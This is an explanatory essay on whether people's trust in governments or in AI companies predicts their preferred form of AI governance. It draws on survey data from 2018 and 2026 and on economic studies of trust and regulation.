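# Does trust in governments or companies predict how people want AI to be governed?

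## What the question is and how surveys measure it

Pollsters have asked the public about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. Some of their questions measure institutional trust, which is confidence that an institution will act competently and in the public interest. Others measure how strict people want the rules to be and who they want to write and enforce them. With earlier technologies, people's attitudes were often related to their trust in institutions. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, review studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators accepted genetically modified food more readily, while people who distrusted the food industry tended to oppose it. The relationship is less settled for AI, partly because people's preferences could depend instead on how dangerous they think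 AI is.

Two hypothetical Americans, Maria and Tom, both put the chance of a serious AI disaster at 20% and think it would be equally terrible. Maria trusts the federal government a great deal and AI companies not at all, while Tom has the opposite view. They must choose between having a federal agency approve every powerful new model before its release and letting companies set the standards themselves. If Maria picks the agency and Tom picks the companies, their shared beliefs about risk cannot explain the difference. If both pick the agency, perhaps a 20% chance of disaster is enough to make anyone want a regulator, even one they distrust. A third person, Lena, who sees the same risk but trusts neither the government nor the companies, may want somebody else in charge.

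### The forms of governance

State-led governance means that a national government sets binding rules for AI, licenses it or runs its development. The MONITOR Act, a bill that US Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, is a clear example. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

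Under company-led governance, or self-regulation, AI companies set and enforce their own rules. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalizing industry self-regulation. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations had asked the Senate for binding standards set by government rather than the companies.

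Multilateral governance means that several governments set rules for AI or run its development together, through a treaty or an international body. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The proposed agreement has four parts: people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good and be kept from bad actors.

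Independent oversight is control or checking by experts or bodies outside both government and the AI industry. It is rarely proposed as a complete plan. The MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organizations for testing, the White House accord includes outside evaluators, and ARI wants mandatory independent audits.

In a public-private partnership, a government and companies share the work. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes one such partnership, in which the three firms agreed to hand over early versions of their models and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations before release. Outsiders may see little of this cooperation. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates object to a confidential process and ask President Trump to publish the voluntary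 framework for federal review of the most advanced models.

Real proposals, then, mix different forms of oversight. Someone who tells a pollster they support the MONITOR Act may like the license, the independent testers, or both. Researchers can get a clearer answer by offering the forms separately. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) gave 2,000 US adults six options for oversight: the US government, another country's government, a single firm, a public-private partnership, a partnership spanning several countries, or no oversight. The list doesn't include a body of independent experts, so Lena would have to settle for a partnership that includes at least one institution she distrusts, or for no oversight.

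### Four questions that polls run together

"Do you trust the government with AI?" could be read as at least four questions, and a person can answer each differently.

**Whom do you trust to develop AI?** Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 how much confidence they had in various actors "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal).

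**Whom do you trust to manage it?** The same respondents also rated actors on their ability to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's interest. The survey asked about the military, the CIA and the FBI only as possible developers, and about state governments and the United Nations only as possible managers. High confidence in the military on this survey is therefore confidence in it as a developer of AI, and doesn't show whether people want the military to write the rules. "Manage" is also ambiguous, because respondents may be thinking of a company managing its own products or a regulator managing an industry.

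**Whom do you trust to regulate it?** This question is about trust to make rules that bind others. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British poll on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. That wording measures trust in the government's competence, while Zhang and Dafoe's measures trust in good intentions. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that later surveys add competence, transparency and honesty. A person who thinks federal officials are well-meaning but incompetent would look trusting on Zhang and Dafoe's question and distrustful on one about competence.

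**How much regulation do you want?** This question is about how strict regulation should be, not who should be in charge of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes softer regulation, such as slowing development without direct enforcement, from stronger regulation, such as an outright ban. A person can want a ban and still doubt that anyone would enforce it honestly.

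The answer format also matters. In a 2022 international survey that Dreksler and colleagues review, majorities endorsed regulation by government, by an independent regulator, by industry and by several of them jointly, so respondents could evidently approve of more than one option. Such ratings show what people would tolerate but are a poor guide to what they would pick if they had to choose. Sargent and colleagues asked respondents to choose.

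Measuring relative trust, meaning how much more a person trusts one institution than another, also requires the same person to rate both institutions. Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five actors drawn at random from fifteen, so only about one respondent in ten would have rated both "tech companies" and the federal government as managers of AI. The design works well for ranking institutions across the whole public, but much less well for computing an individual's relative trust.

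### Why averages cannot show prediction

Suppose that most people in a country distrust AI companies and most also want more regulation. Those two percentages do not show that distrust leads people to want regulation.

Two British figures from Dreksler and colleagues make the point. In May 2023, 18% of adults had confidence that tech companies would develop AI responsibly. In September 2023, 60% of respondents in another survey thought that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Treat these, for the sake of the example, as answers from the same 100 people. All three of the following patterns fit the two figures exactly (rounded to whole people):

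| Possible pattern | Want more regulation, among the 18 who have confidence in companies | Want more regulation, among the other 82 |
|---|---|---|
| People without confidence want more regulation | 0 (0%) | 60 (73%) |
| No link | 11 (60%) | 49 (60%) |
| People with confidence want more regulation | 18 (100%) | 42 (51%) |

If 82 of 100 people lack confidence in companies and 60 want more regulation, at least 42 must be in both groups, since 82 and 60 add up to 142. This overlap results from the size of the groups, and it exists even when people who have confidence in companies are more likely to want more regulation. Smaller groups might not overlap at all. If 45% distrust companies and 45% want regulation, they could be entirely different people.

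To learn whether trust predicts preferences about AI governance, a researcher needs answers about both from the same individuals. Comparing countries is not enough, because countries with more distrust of companies might also show more support for regulation due to their history or press, even if people within each country support regulation equally whether or not they trust companies.

### The regression model

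Regression is the usual way of analyzing such answers. The researcher picks an outcome to predict and some predictors, meaning measured traits that may help to tell people's answers apart. A computer then finds the formula whose predictions come closest, over the whole sample, to the answers people really gave. For the question here the formula is:

preference = a + b1 × trust in government + b2 × trust in companies + b3 × risk beliefs

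Let the preference run from 0 (companies should make all the rules) to 10 (government should make them all). Trust runs from 0 to 3, and risk beliefs are the chance of disaster in percent. The number *a* is the predicted preference of someone who scores zero on every predictor. Each coefficient *b* is the difference in preference that goes with one more unit of its predictor when the others are held constant, meaning among people who are alike on them. The example gives Maria and Tom equal risk beliefs, but real samples contain few such pairs, so the regression uses everyone and assumes that one more unit of trust makes the same difference to the prediction whatever a person's risk beliefs.

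This example uses invented coefficients of a = 4, b1 = 1, b2 = −1 and b3 = 0.05. Maria's trust is 3 for government and 0 for companies, and her risk figure is 20%, so her predicted score is 4 + 3 − 0 + 1 = 8. Tom's trust is 0 for government and 3 for companies, with the same risk figure, so his predicted score is 4 + 0 − 3 + 1 = 2. The six-point gap is entirely due to trust.

The coefficients of 1 for trust and 0.05 for risk don't show which matters more, because one unit of trust is a third of its scale and one unit of risk is a single percentage point. Researchers therefore often report standardized coefficients, which measure everything in standard deviations. A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. A standardized coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation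 in a predictor, with the other predictors held constant. Suppose the standard deviations in the invented example were 0.8 for trust in government, 25 for risk and 2.5 for the preference. The standardized coefficients would be 1 × 0.8 / 2.5 = 0.32 for trust and 0.05 × 25 / 2.5 = 0.5 for risk, so risk would be the stronger predictor.

Why include trust in companies and trust in government separately? Because some people trust every institution and others trust none. This general trust can mask relative trust. If people who trust the government also tend to trust companies, the two may pull their preferences in opposite directions, and a simple comparison of high and low trust in government would show next to nothing. A little algebra separates them. Call the average of a person's two trust scores general trust, and the government score minus the company score relative trust. The two trust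 terms in the model then equal

(b1 + b2) × general trust + ½ (b1 − b2) × relative trust

When b1 is positive and b2 is negative, the part for relative trust is always positive, while the part for general trust shrinks as b1 and b2 get closer in size. In the invented example, the part for general trust is zero, so Lena, who trusts nobody, scores 5, and so would someone with the same fears who trusts both sides completely. Only the difference between the two kinds of trust affects the prediction there, which is why a positive b1 with a negative b2 is a sign of relative trust. If both coefficients had the same sign and size, only general trust would count.

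Research on regulation outside AI suggests that trust in governments and trust in companies may both matter. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2010 study by Aghion and colleagues in which general distrust was associated with more support for government regulation, even among people who saw the government as corrupt. In a follow-up with more extensive data, Pitlik and Kouba (2015) found that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than major companies.

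Three views of public opinion on AI make different predictions about the coefficients:

| View | Preference in question | b1 (government) | b2 (companies) | b3 (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative trust decides | State-led over company-led governance | Positive | Negative | Small next to b1 and b2 |
| Beliefs about risk decide | State-led over company-led governance | Near zero | Near zero | Positive |
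| People who distrust both want independent or shared control | Independent or shared control over either side alone | Negative | Negative | No firm prediction |

Testing the view about people who distrust both sides requires a different outcome measure, because a scale from companies to government can't record what Lena wants. Strictly, the test also needs a term that multiplies the two kinds of trust. Without it, the model only adds the separate contributions of each kind of distrust, so it can't test whether the combination itself matters.

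How much existing studies can settle depends partly on the outcome they measure. Bullock and colleagues hypothesize, as in the first row of the table, that trust in government raises support for regulation, because people back rules when they trust the regulator, and that trust in AI companies lowers it. But they measure how much regulation people want, which is not quite the same as who people think should be in charge. Zhang and Dafoe found in a regression that trust did not predict support for *developing* AI, which leaves the question of governance open. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper with 14,239 observations, comes closer in its predictors, because it includes trust in government, trust in tech firms and perceived AI risk in a single regression. Few studies measure all three predictors and the preferred form of governance in the same people.

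Even a complete set of answers would need careful interpretation. Trust may shape beliefs about risk; Zhang and Dafoe mention research in which people with higher general trust saw less danger in technology. Suppose Tom puts the chance of disaster at 20% rather than 40% because he trusts AI companies. Holding risk constant then removes part of the effect of his trust, so a b2 near zero would show only that trust in companies has no link to his preference beyond its link to risk. A predictor also isn't necessarily a cause. Loyalty to a political party, for instance, could raise both a person's trust in the current government and their support for its AI policy.

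## Whom people say they trust with AI

### The 2018 survey

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. They introduced AI to respondents with examples such as translation, spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. Both worked at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov collected the answers online, and two philanthropic funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, paid for the research.

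Since each respondent rated only five actors as developers of AI and five as managers of it, each actor received ratings from about 600 to 830 people. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published the full results. These are the shares of respondents who had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in the main actors (a dash marks a question that the survey didn't include):

| Actor | To develop AI | To manage AI |
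|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| "Tech companies" | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| Intergovernmental research organizations, such as CERN | 41% | 37% |
| Amazon | 40% | 35% |
| Nonprofit AI research organizations, such as OpenAI | 40% | – |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups | – | 39% |
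| Non-governmental scientific organizations | – | 38% |
| Apple | 37% | 33% |
| US government ("civilian" for developing, "federal" for managing) | 30% | 27% |
| United Nations | – | 29% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

More respondents had confidence in tech companies to manage AI than in the federal government, 42% compared with 27%. (Zhang and Dafoe's own article gives 41% and 26%.) Nearly a third had no confidence at all in the federal government in this role.

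The lead was for "tech companies" as a category more than for particular firms. The five named firms averaged 32% as managers, ten points below the category, and Facebook scored six points below the government. Perhaps people think of companies they trust more when none are named.

Forty-one percent of respondents had "no confidence" in Facebook as a developer of AI. Two months earlier, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress about the scandal over the leak of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The scandal can't fully explain the low rating, because Facebook had already scored well below other actors in a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017.

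Expert bodies were rated lower because they were less well known. About 21% of respondents answered "I don't know" for non-governmental scientific organizations, compared with 13% for tech companies. Excluding those answers, 48% expressed confidence in each. So even in 2018 it was debatable whether Americans preferred companies to experts as managers of AI, although they clearly rated companies above the government.

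### American polls in 2026

Most US adults say they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 45% said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot.

That result alone doesn't show whether people trust the government more. A University of Southern California (USC) survey allows a more direct comparison because it used the same wording for both. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that 71% of 2,980 Americans did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society in the development of data centers, compared with 59% for the national government. Data centers raise questions about electricity, water and land that an AI model doesn't, so the result may not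 apply to AI in general. A USC center for climate journalism commissioned the survey for a podcast on energy.

The same article calls distrust of big tech a "key predictor" of wanting regulation. But its only evidence is that 71% distrust big tech and 76% think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. Two groups that large would overlap whether or not one attitude predicts the other.

Verasight, a commercial survey company, polled 1,690 adults in June 2026, while the US government and Anthropic were publicly disputing the safety of a new model. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 30% trusted the government more to judge the safety of AI models, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% picked neither. Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also favored it, even though the president was a Republican.

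Verasight also asked who should have final authority when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 19% of respondents would give the government the last word without trusting it more than Anthropic to judge a model's safety. Something other than relative trust must explain their choice. They may think that a public authority should decide safety disputes even if it isn't especially good at judging them, or they may have a lower opinion of other AI companies than of Anthropic.

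Neither of Verasight's two questions let respondents choose an outside expert. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, did offer that option in a survey of October 1–5. It asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. The results appear in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

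- independent experts outside the government and the AI industry: 48%
- a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- an international organization, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
- none of those listed: 17%

Experts also came first in a national survey from the spring of 2026 by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts, 61% tech companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom has an interest in the result for experts, since it wants third-party experts to have a real role in overseeing AI. It has no obvious financial reason to favor companies, since it says its money comes from philanthropists and that it takes no corporate donations. Navigator found the same preference for experts with a different question, so Fathom's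 position on third-party oversight probably doesn't explain why they ranked first. The second place for tech companies is harder to reconcile with the other polls.

### Other countries

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG that measured confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Confidence was highest in China (86%), followed by India (70%) and Singapore (60%). It was lower in the United States (49%), Japan (47%) and the United Kingdom (45%). Some of the gap between China and the democracies may exist because people in China feel less free to criticize their government in a survey.

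KPMG's figure for Americans is almost twice the 27% GovAI found in 2018, but the difference isn't good evidence that trust rose, because GovAI asked about good intentions and KPMG's figure is about ability.

The British figure of 45% for the government regulating AI can't be compared directly with the 18% of British adults who had confidence in tech companies that year, because the question about companies was about developing AI, not regulating it.

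*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research for GovAI by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), concludes that in Britain and the United States, trust in tech companies to govern themselves is low to middling, and trust in governments is often not high either. More recent surveys suggest that Americans aren't alone in distrusting AI's makers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes polls on both sides of the Atlantic in which people also distrust the executives who promote the technology.

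### Why the polls disagree

Here are the American results that allow some comparison of companies with government:

| Poll | What it measured | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Confidence to manage AI in the public's interest | 42% (tech companies) | 27% (federal government) |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Trust to govern AI | 61% (tech companies) | 51% (federal agencies), 37% (elected officials) |
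| Verasight, June 2026 | More trusted to judge the safety of AI models | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% (US government) |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should have final authority in a dispute over safety | 15% (AI companies) | 49% (US government) |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Among the three most trusted regulators | 21% (AI companies) | 33% (new federal agency) |
| Millman, October 2026 | No trust at all on data centers (a high number is bad) | 71% (big tech) | 59% (national government) |

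In 2026 surveys, trust in companies ranged from 14% to 61%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Public opinion may have changed during the year, but it's unlikely to have changed that much, and it would have had to swing back and forth to match the results.

People with the same opinions can appear to trust AI companies more when a poll asks them to rate institutions than when it asks them to choose the ones they trust most. Suppose everyone in a country trusts independent experts a great deal and AI companies a fair amount. All of them will express trust in companies if a pollster asks them to rate each one, but none will pick companies if asked which one they trust most. Navigator's 21% and Fathom's 61% could therefore both be accurate, because someone who trusts AI companies but trusts three other bodies more wouldn't name them to Navigator.

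Navigator's 33% is support for one particular agency and may understate trust in the government as a whole. Out of every 100 respondents, 83 named at least one entity, and each could name up to three, for a maximum of 249 choices. The four published options account for 123 of these. The rest either went unused or went to options that the release doesn't report, which may include existing government bodies.

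How much trust people report depends partly on which companies the question mentions. In 2018, trust was four points lower for Microsoft and 21 points lower for Facebook than for "tech companies" in general. A survey that names Anthropic during a public row with the government could easily find less trust than one that asks about tech companies in general. Quinnipiac asked about leaders, which probably made respondents think of a few famous executives, and it asked after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. Fathom's survey had ended by then. The "nonprofit" category has changed too. GovAI's questionnaire used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit AI research organization, but respondents today would presumably count it among the AI companies.

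Fathom's respondents trusted federal agencies 14 points more than elected officials. Politicians also did badly in a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In that poll, 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. The same poll found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People who think of Trump or Congress when asked about "the government" may therefore answer very differently from people who think of food inspectors.

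An agency that doesn't exist yet has no record for people to criticize, and pollsters can describe it attractively. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey by the Harris Poll and HarrisX for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share who picked a new federal agency in Navigator's survey the same month. The word "bipartisan" may have reassured people who distrust whichever party is in power, and people can want an agency to exist without ranking it among the bodies they trust most.

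In 2018, trust differed only modestly depending on whether an institution would develop AI or manage it. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each scored three to six points lower as managers than as developers, and "tech companies" scored three points lower. A question about regulating AI might have produced a wider gap, because regulation suggests power over others, and people may see a conflict of interest when a company judges its own products. Verasight found signs of that suspicion, with only 9% of respondents saying that AI companies propose regulations out of a genuine wish to protect the public and 43% saying that the proposals mainly serve the companies.

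Some surveys ask about a different task for each institution. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* describes a widespread lack of confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop it responsibly. These questions suit each institution's role, but they are a poor way to measure relative trust, since a person could doubt the government's competence and the companies' motives equally without preferring either as a regulator.

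### Have companies lost their lead over government?

In most of the 2026 polls, respondents say they trust the government more than companies with AI. This is true of both of Verasight's questions, Navigator's list and the USC survey, and Fathom's poll is the only exception, with companies ranking higher.

Fathom's question, however, looks like the closest match to GovAI's. Both cover the governance of AI broadly, use the general label "tech companies", and report a separate level of trust for each institution. GovAI's 2018 question used the term "the federal government", which presumably meant some mixture of agencies and elected officials. In Fathom's results, companies lead agencies by ten points and elected officials by 24, and GovAI's 15-point lead for companies falls between the two. Fathom also reports that its ranking has held in all three waves of its polling, which began about two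 years earlier. This evidence suggests that companies' lead over government has not reversed.

The polls that favor the government differ from GovAI's in ways that could by themselves have changed the result. Verasight named a single firm, and in 2018 naming a firm was enough to make Facebook rank below the government. Navigator offered an agency with no track record. Verasight's question about final authority isn't strictly about trust, and GovAI didn't ask it, so Americans might have given the government final authority in 2018 too.

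The evidence that distrust of companies has grown is stronger. In 2018, 20% of Americans had no confidence at all in tech companies to manage AI. In September 2026, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, slightly worse than Facebook's rating as a developer just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The change in wording from companies to their leaders could explain part of the 25-point rise, but probably not all of it.

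But trust in the government may also have fallen. In 2018, 32% of people had no confidence in it, and in the USC survey 59% had none on the narrower subject of data centers. If both institutions lost trust, their order depends on which lost more, and we can't tell that from the available figures. A reversal is plausible, particularly for the power to regulate, but the wording of the questions has changed too much to establish one. Asking a new sample GovAI's 2018 questions word for word would test this. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in research on public opinion about AI.

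## The view that relative trust in government and companies decides

Very few people can check whether an AI model is safe. A voter can't test whether a new model could help terrorists build a weapon, and most voters couldn't evaluate the developer's tests. They have to rely on somebody else's judgment, much as shoppers do with genetically modified food. Deciding who should control AI therefore means deciding whose judgment to rely on.

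On this view, people decide who should control AI by comparing how much they trust the government and companies. Suppose Tom thinks companies in charge of AI would have a 10% chance of abusing their position and the government would have a 30% chance. He prefers the companies. If a scandal raises his estimate for companies to 25%, he trusts them much less but still prefers them. If his estimate for the government had instead fallen to 5%, he would have switched sides without changing his mind about companies. We therefore can't predict his choice from only one of the two estimates.

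Economists have applied the same reasoning to regulation in general. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government...*, describes a framework from 2003 in which a society picks the amount of regulation that minimizes the total harm from abuse by businesses and officials. More regulation reduces harm by businesses but gives officials more chances to take bribes or do favors for an industry. Under this framework, people who trust companies less should want more regulation, and people who trust the government less should want less. Czeglédi, an economist at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, calls this the comparative institutions interpretation and argues against it.

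Tom's choice also leaves out the fact that a licensing agency for AI wouldn't replace the companies, which would go on building the models. The agency would add a second check, which could be worth having even if its officials were no more honest than the companies, provided it stopped more harm than it caused.

### Why people might want regulation from corrupt officials

Aghion, Algan and colleagues built an economic model of this possibility in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010). Everyone in the model grows up either civic or uncivic and can then start a business. A business earns its owner somewhere between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. An uncivic owner's business also does damage *e* to society, for instance through pollution. Because *e* is always greater than 1, the damage is more than the owner could ever earn.

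People vote on whether officials should control who may open a business. The officials come from the same population as the owners, so the two groups are equally honest on average. Civic officials can't tell good applicants from bad ones and refuse everybody. Uncivic officials sell permits, which civic owners refuse to buy. If an official asks for a bribe *b*, only the uncivic owners who would earn more than *b* pay it, and they make up a share 1 − *b* of all uncivic owners. The official's income is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*), which is highest when *b* is ½.

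Let α be the share of people who are civic. If we ignore a small bonus that the model gives civic owners to break ties, the net output per person is:

without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)*e*

with regulation: ½ (1 − α)² (¾ − *e*)

The squared term appears because a business opens under regulation only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official. Only the higher-earning half of those owners pay the bribe, and they earn ¾ on average.

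Suppose that *e* is 2 and nobody is civic. Net output is −1.5 without regulation and about −0.6 with it, because corrupt officials still block half of the harmful businesses. A complete ban would raise output to zero, so voters who already have corrupt regulation want even more of it. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." If everyone is civic, output is ½ without regulation and zero with it, so voters want none. For this value of *e*, voters switch from wanting regulation to opposing it when about 73% of people are civic.

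Aghion and colleagues explain why some countries have high trust and few rules while others have low trust and many. In their account, both situations sustain themselves. Where officials control who can start a business, people who pay and take bribes do better than people who refuse, so families raise uncivic children. Where there is no regulation, civic people do slightly better.

In this model, owners and officials are equally honest, so only general trust varies. Less trust in everybody leads to more demand for regulation, which means b1 + b2 is negative in the regression model. If only relative trust mattered, b1 + b2 would be zero.

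Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. The link disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to formerly socialist countries that had high distrust but hadn't yet rebuilt their regulations.

They also compared individual answers from people in the same country, using the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. On a 10-point scale of whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, those with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.20 points higher than everyone else. Those with no confidence in civil servants scored only 0.03 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So distrust of officials didn't make people want less government, although both differences are small for a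 10-point scale.

Results from a 2006 survey of post-communist countries are harder to explain by relative trust alone. People who distrusted their government were 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy could be preferable to a market one, and people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely. But each regression includes only one kind of distrust. Many people who distrust the government presumably distrust companies too, which could account for the 3 points.

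The model also implies that policy can change trust. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose about 12 points more in formerly socialist countries, which were opening their markets, than in the rich democracies. A correlation between trust and preferred regulation could therefore partly reflect the effect of regulation on trust.

### Distrust of companies and distrust of the state

Pitlik and Kouba (2014) object in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* that people who distrust strangers are likely to distrust officials as well. If they distrust officials more than companies, they have no reason to want more regulation. Whether distrust leads people to support intervention should therefore depend on which of the two they distrust more.

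To test this, they used answers that more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries gave to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart between 1990 and 2008. They combined three questions into an index of support for government intervention: whether government should own more businesses, whether it should take more responsibility for people, and whether competition is harmful. They measured trust in the state as a person's average confidence in the civil service, the courts, the government and parliament, and trust in companies as confidence in "major companies". All three measures ran from 0 to 1. The regressions controlled for each person's age, sex, income, education, health and employment, as well as the country and the survey wave.

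People who distrusted strangers also trusted the state and companies slightly less. Their average trust in the state was 0.43, compared with 0.49 among people who trusted strangers. For companies, the averages were 0.43 and 0.46. Trust in strangers had no detectable link to support for intervention when Pitlik and Kouba included it in their analysis without the measures of institutional trust.

The difference between a person's trust in the state and their trust in companies was linked to their score on the index. The coefficient was 0.07, so someone with complete trust in the state and none in companies would score 0.14 higher than someone with the opposite views. The link was about twice as strong among people who trusted strangers as among people who didn't. It hardly changed when Pitlik and Kouba controlled for where people placed themselves between left and right, so it isn't just a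 sign of general political ideology.

This result is weaker evidence for relative trust than it appears, because using the difference as the predictor forces the two kinds of trust to have equal and opposite effects. When Pitlik and Kouba entered them separately, the coefficient was −0.093 for companies (standardized, −0.12) and 0.022 for the state (standardized, 0.02), the latter barely distinguishable from zero. Pitlik and Kouba (2015) later published a version with about 130,000 people in forty countries and again found that confidence in companies mattered more.

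Even the larger of these links is modest. The regression with social trust but no institutional trust explained about 13% of the variation in support for intervention, and the one with both kinds of institutional trust about 14%. Trust helps predict what people want from government in general, but "decides" is much too strong a word.

### Does only trust in companies matter?

Czeglédi took the separation further, with data on 346,032 people in 113 countries. Czeglédi ran 289 new regressions, one for each country in each survey wave, and combined them in a meta-analysis that treated each regression as a study, whereas most meta-analyses pool published studies. The outcome combined the same three questions that Pitlik and Kouba had used, and the measure of trust in the state was confidence in the government alone.

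The average standardized coefficient for trust in companies was between −0.03 and −0.08, depending on the wave. For trust in the government, it was between −0.01 and 0.02. Czeglédi concludes that only trust in companies matters.

This suggests a symmetric version of the view, in which trust in the government and trust in companies count equally in opposite directions, and an asymmetric version, in which only trust in companies counts. The table below compares them for Maria, Tom, Lena and a fourth person, Omar, who trusts both the government and companies completely. All four put the chance of an AI disaster at 20%. The symmetric column uses the coefficients from the earlier invented example. The asymmetric column sets b1 to 0 and b2 to −2, and raises *a* to 7 so that the scores cover the same range. As before, a higher score means more support for rules made by government. The last column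 applies Pitlik and Kouba's separate estimates to the same four people, with scores on Pitlik and Kouba's index and relative to Lena.

| Person | Trusts | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Pitlik and Kouba's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Government only | 8 | 8 | +0.02 |
| Lena | Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Omar | Both | 5 | 2 | −0.07 |
| Tom | Companies only | 2 | 2 | −0.09 |

Lena and Omar are the useful cases for choosing between the versions, because Maria and Tom get the same scores in both. The estimates put Lena close to Maria and Omar close to Tom, as the asymmetric version does. If that version is right, people turn to the government when they don't trust companies, whatever they think of the government, so they aren't really comparing institutions.

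Czeglédi explains this by the nirvana fallacy, the mistake of comparing a flawed market with an ideal government. According to Czeglédi, people think of trust as a matter of intentions. They expect bad results from companies with bad motives, overlooking how competition can restrain those companies, and they don't count the government's failings against regulation.

Czeglédi's evidence for this explanation is indirect. The surveys didn't ask people what they expected regulation to cost, so the evidence comes from differences between countries. If people weighed companies against government, distrust of companies should matter most where government works well, because regulation there is a better remedy. Czeglédi instead expected distrust to matter most in individualist countries, where people emphasize looking after themselves and their families more than duties to the group. People there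 may generally want freer markets but be quicker to resent a company that treats someone unfairly, and regulation is a way to punish the company.

The results support individualism as an explanation more than the quality of a country's regulation, which had a weaker and less consistent link. In the pooled regression, on 168 country-waves, the coefficient for trust in companies was 0.029 more negative in a country as individualist as the United States than in one as individualist as Germany, a large difference compared with averages of −0.03 to −0.08. Two other measures of individualism gave similar results. But an individualist public could compare institutions carefully and have higher standards for companies, so these results don't show that people commit the nirvana fallacy.

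Trust in the government also evidently matters in many places, despite the claim that it doesn't, but in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. Its coefficient was statistically significant in 123 of the 289 samples, when chance alone would produce about 14. Of those 123 coefficients, 57 were positive and 66 were negative. Neither individualism nor the quality of institutions explained the direction. Perhaps it depends on who is in office, since people who trust a government because it favors free markets may also want less intervention.

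In *Cooperation or Punishment*, Harring and Lapuente (2016) offer another explanation for the negative coefficients. In data on 40,000 people in 37 countries, they found that those who distrusted public institutions wanted more environmental regulation but were less willing to pay taxes for it. They suggest that distrustful people support harsh rules to punish everyone, including those who behave well. But they measured support for regulation by whether people agreed that the government should reduce pollution "but it should not cost me any money". This is a weak measure, since people might agree mainly because they don't want to pay.

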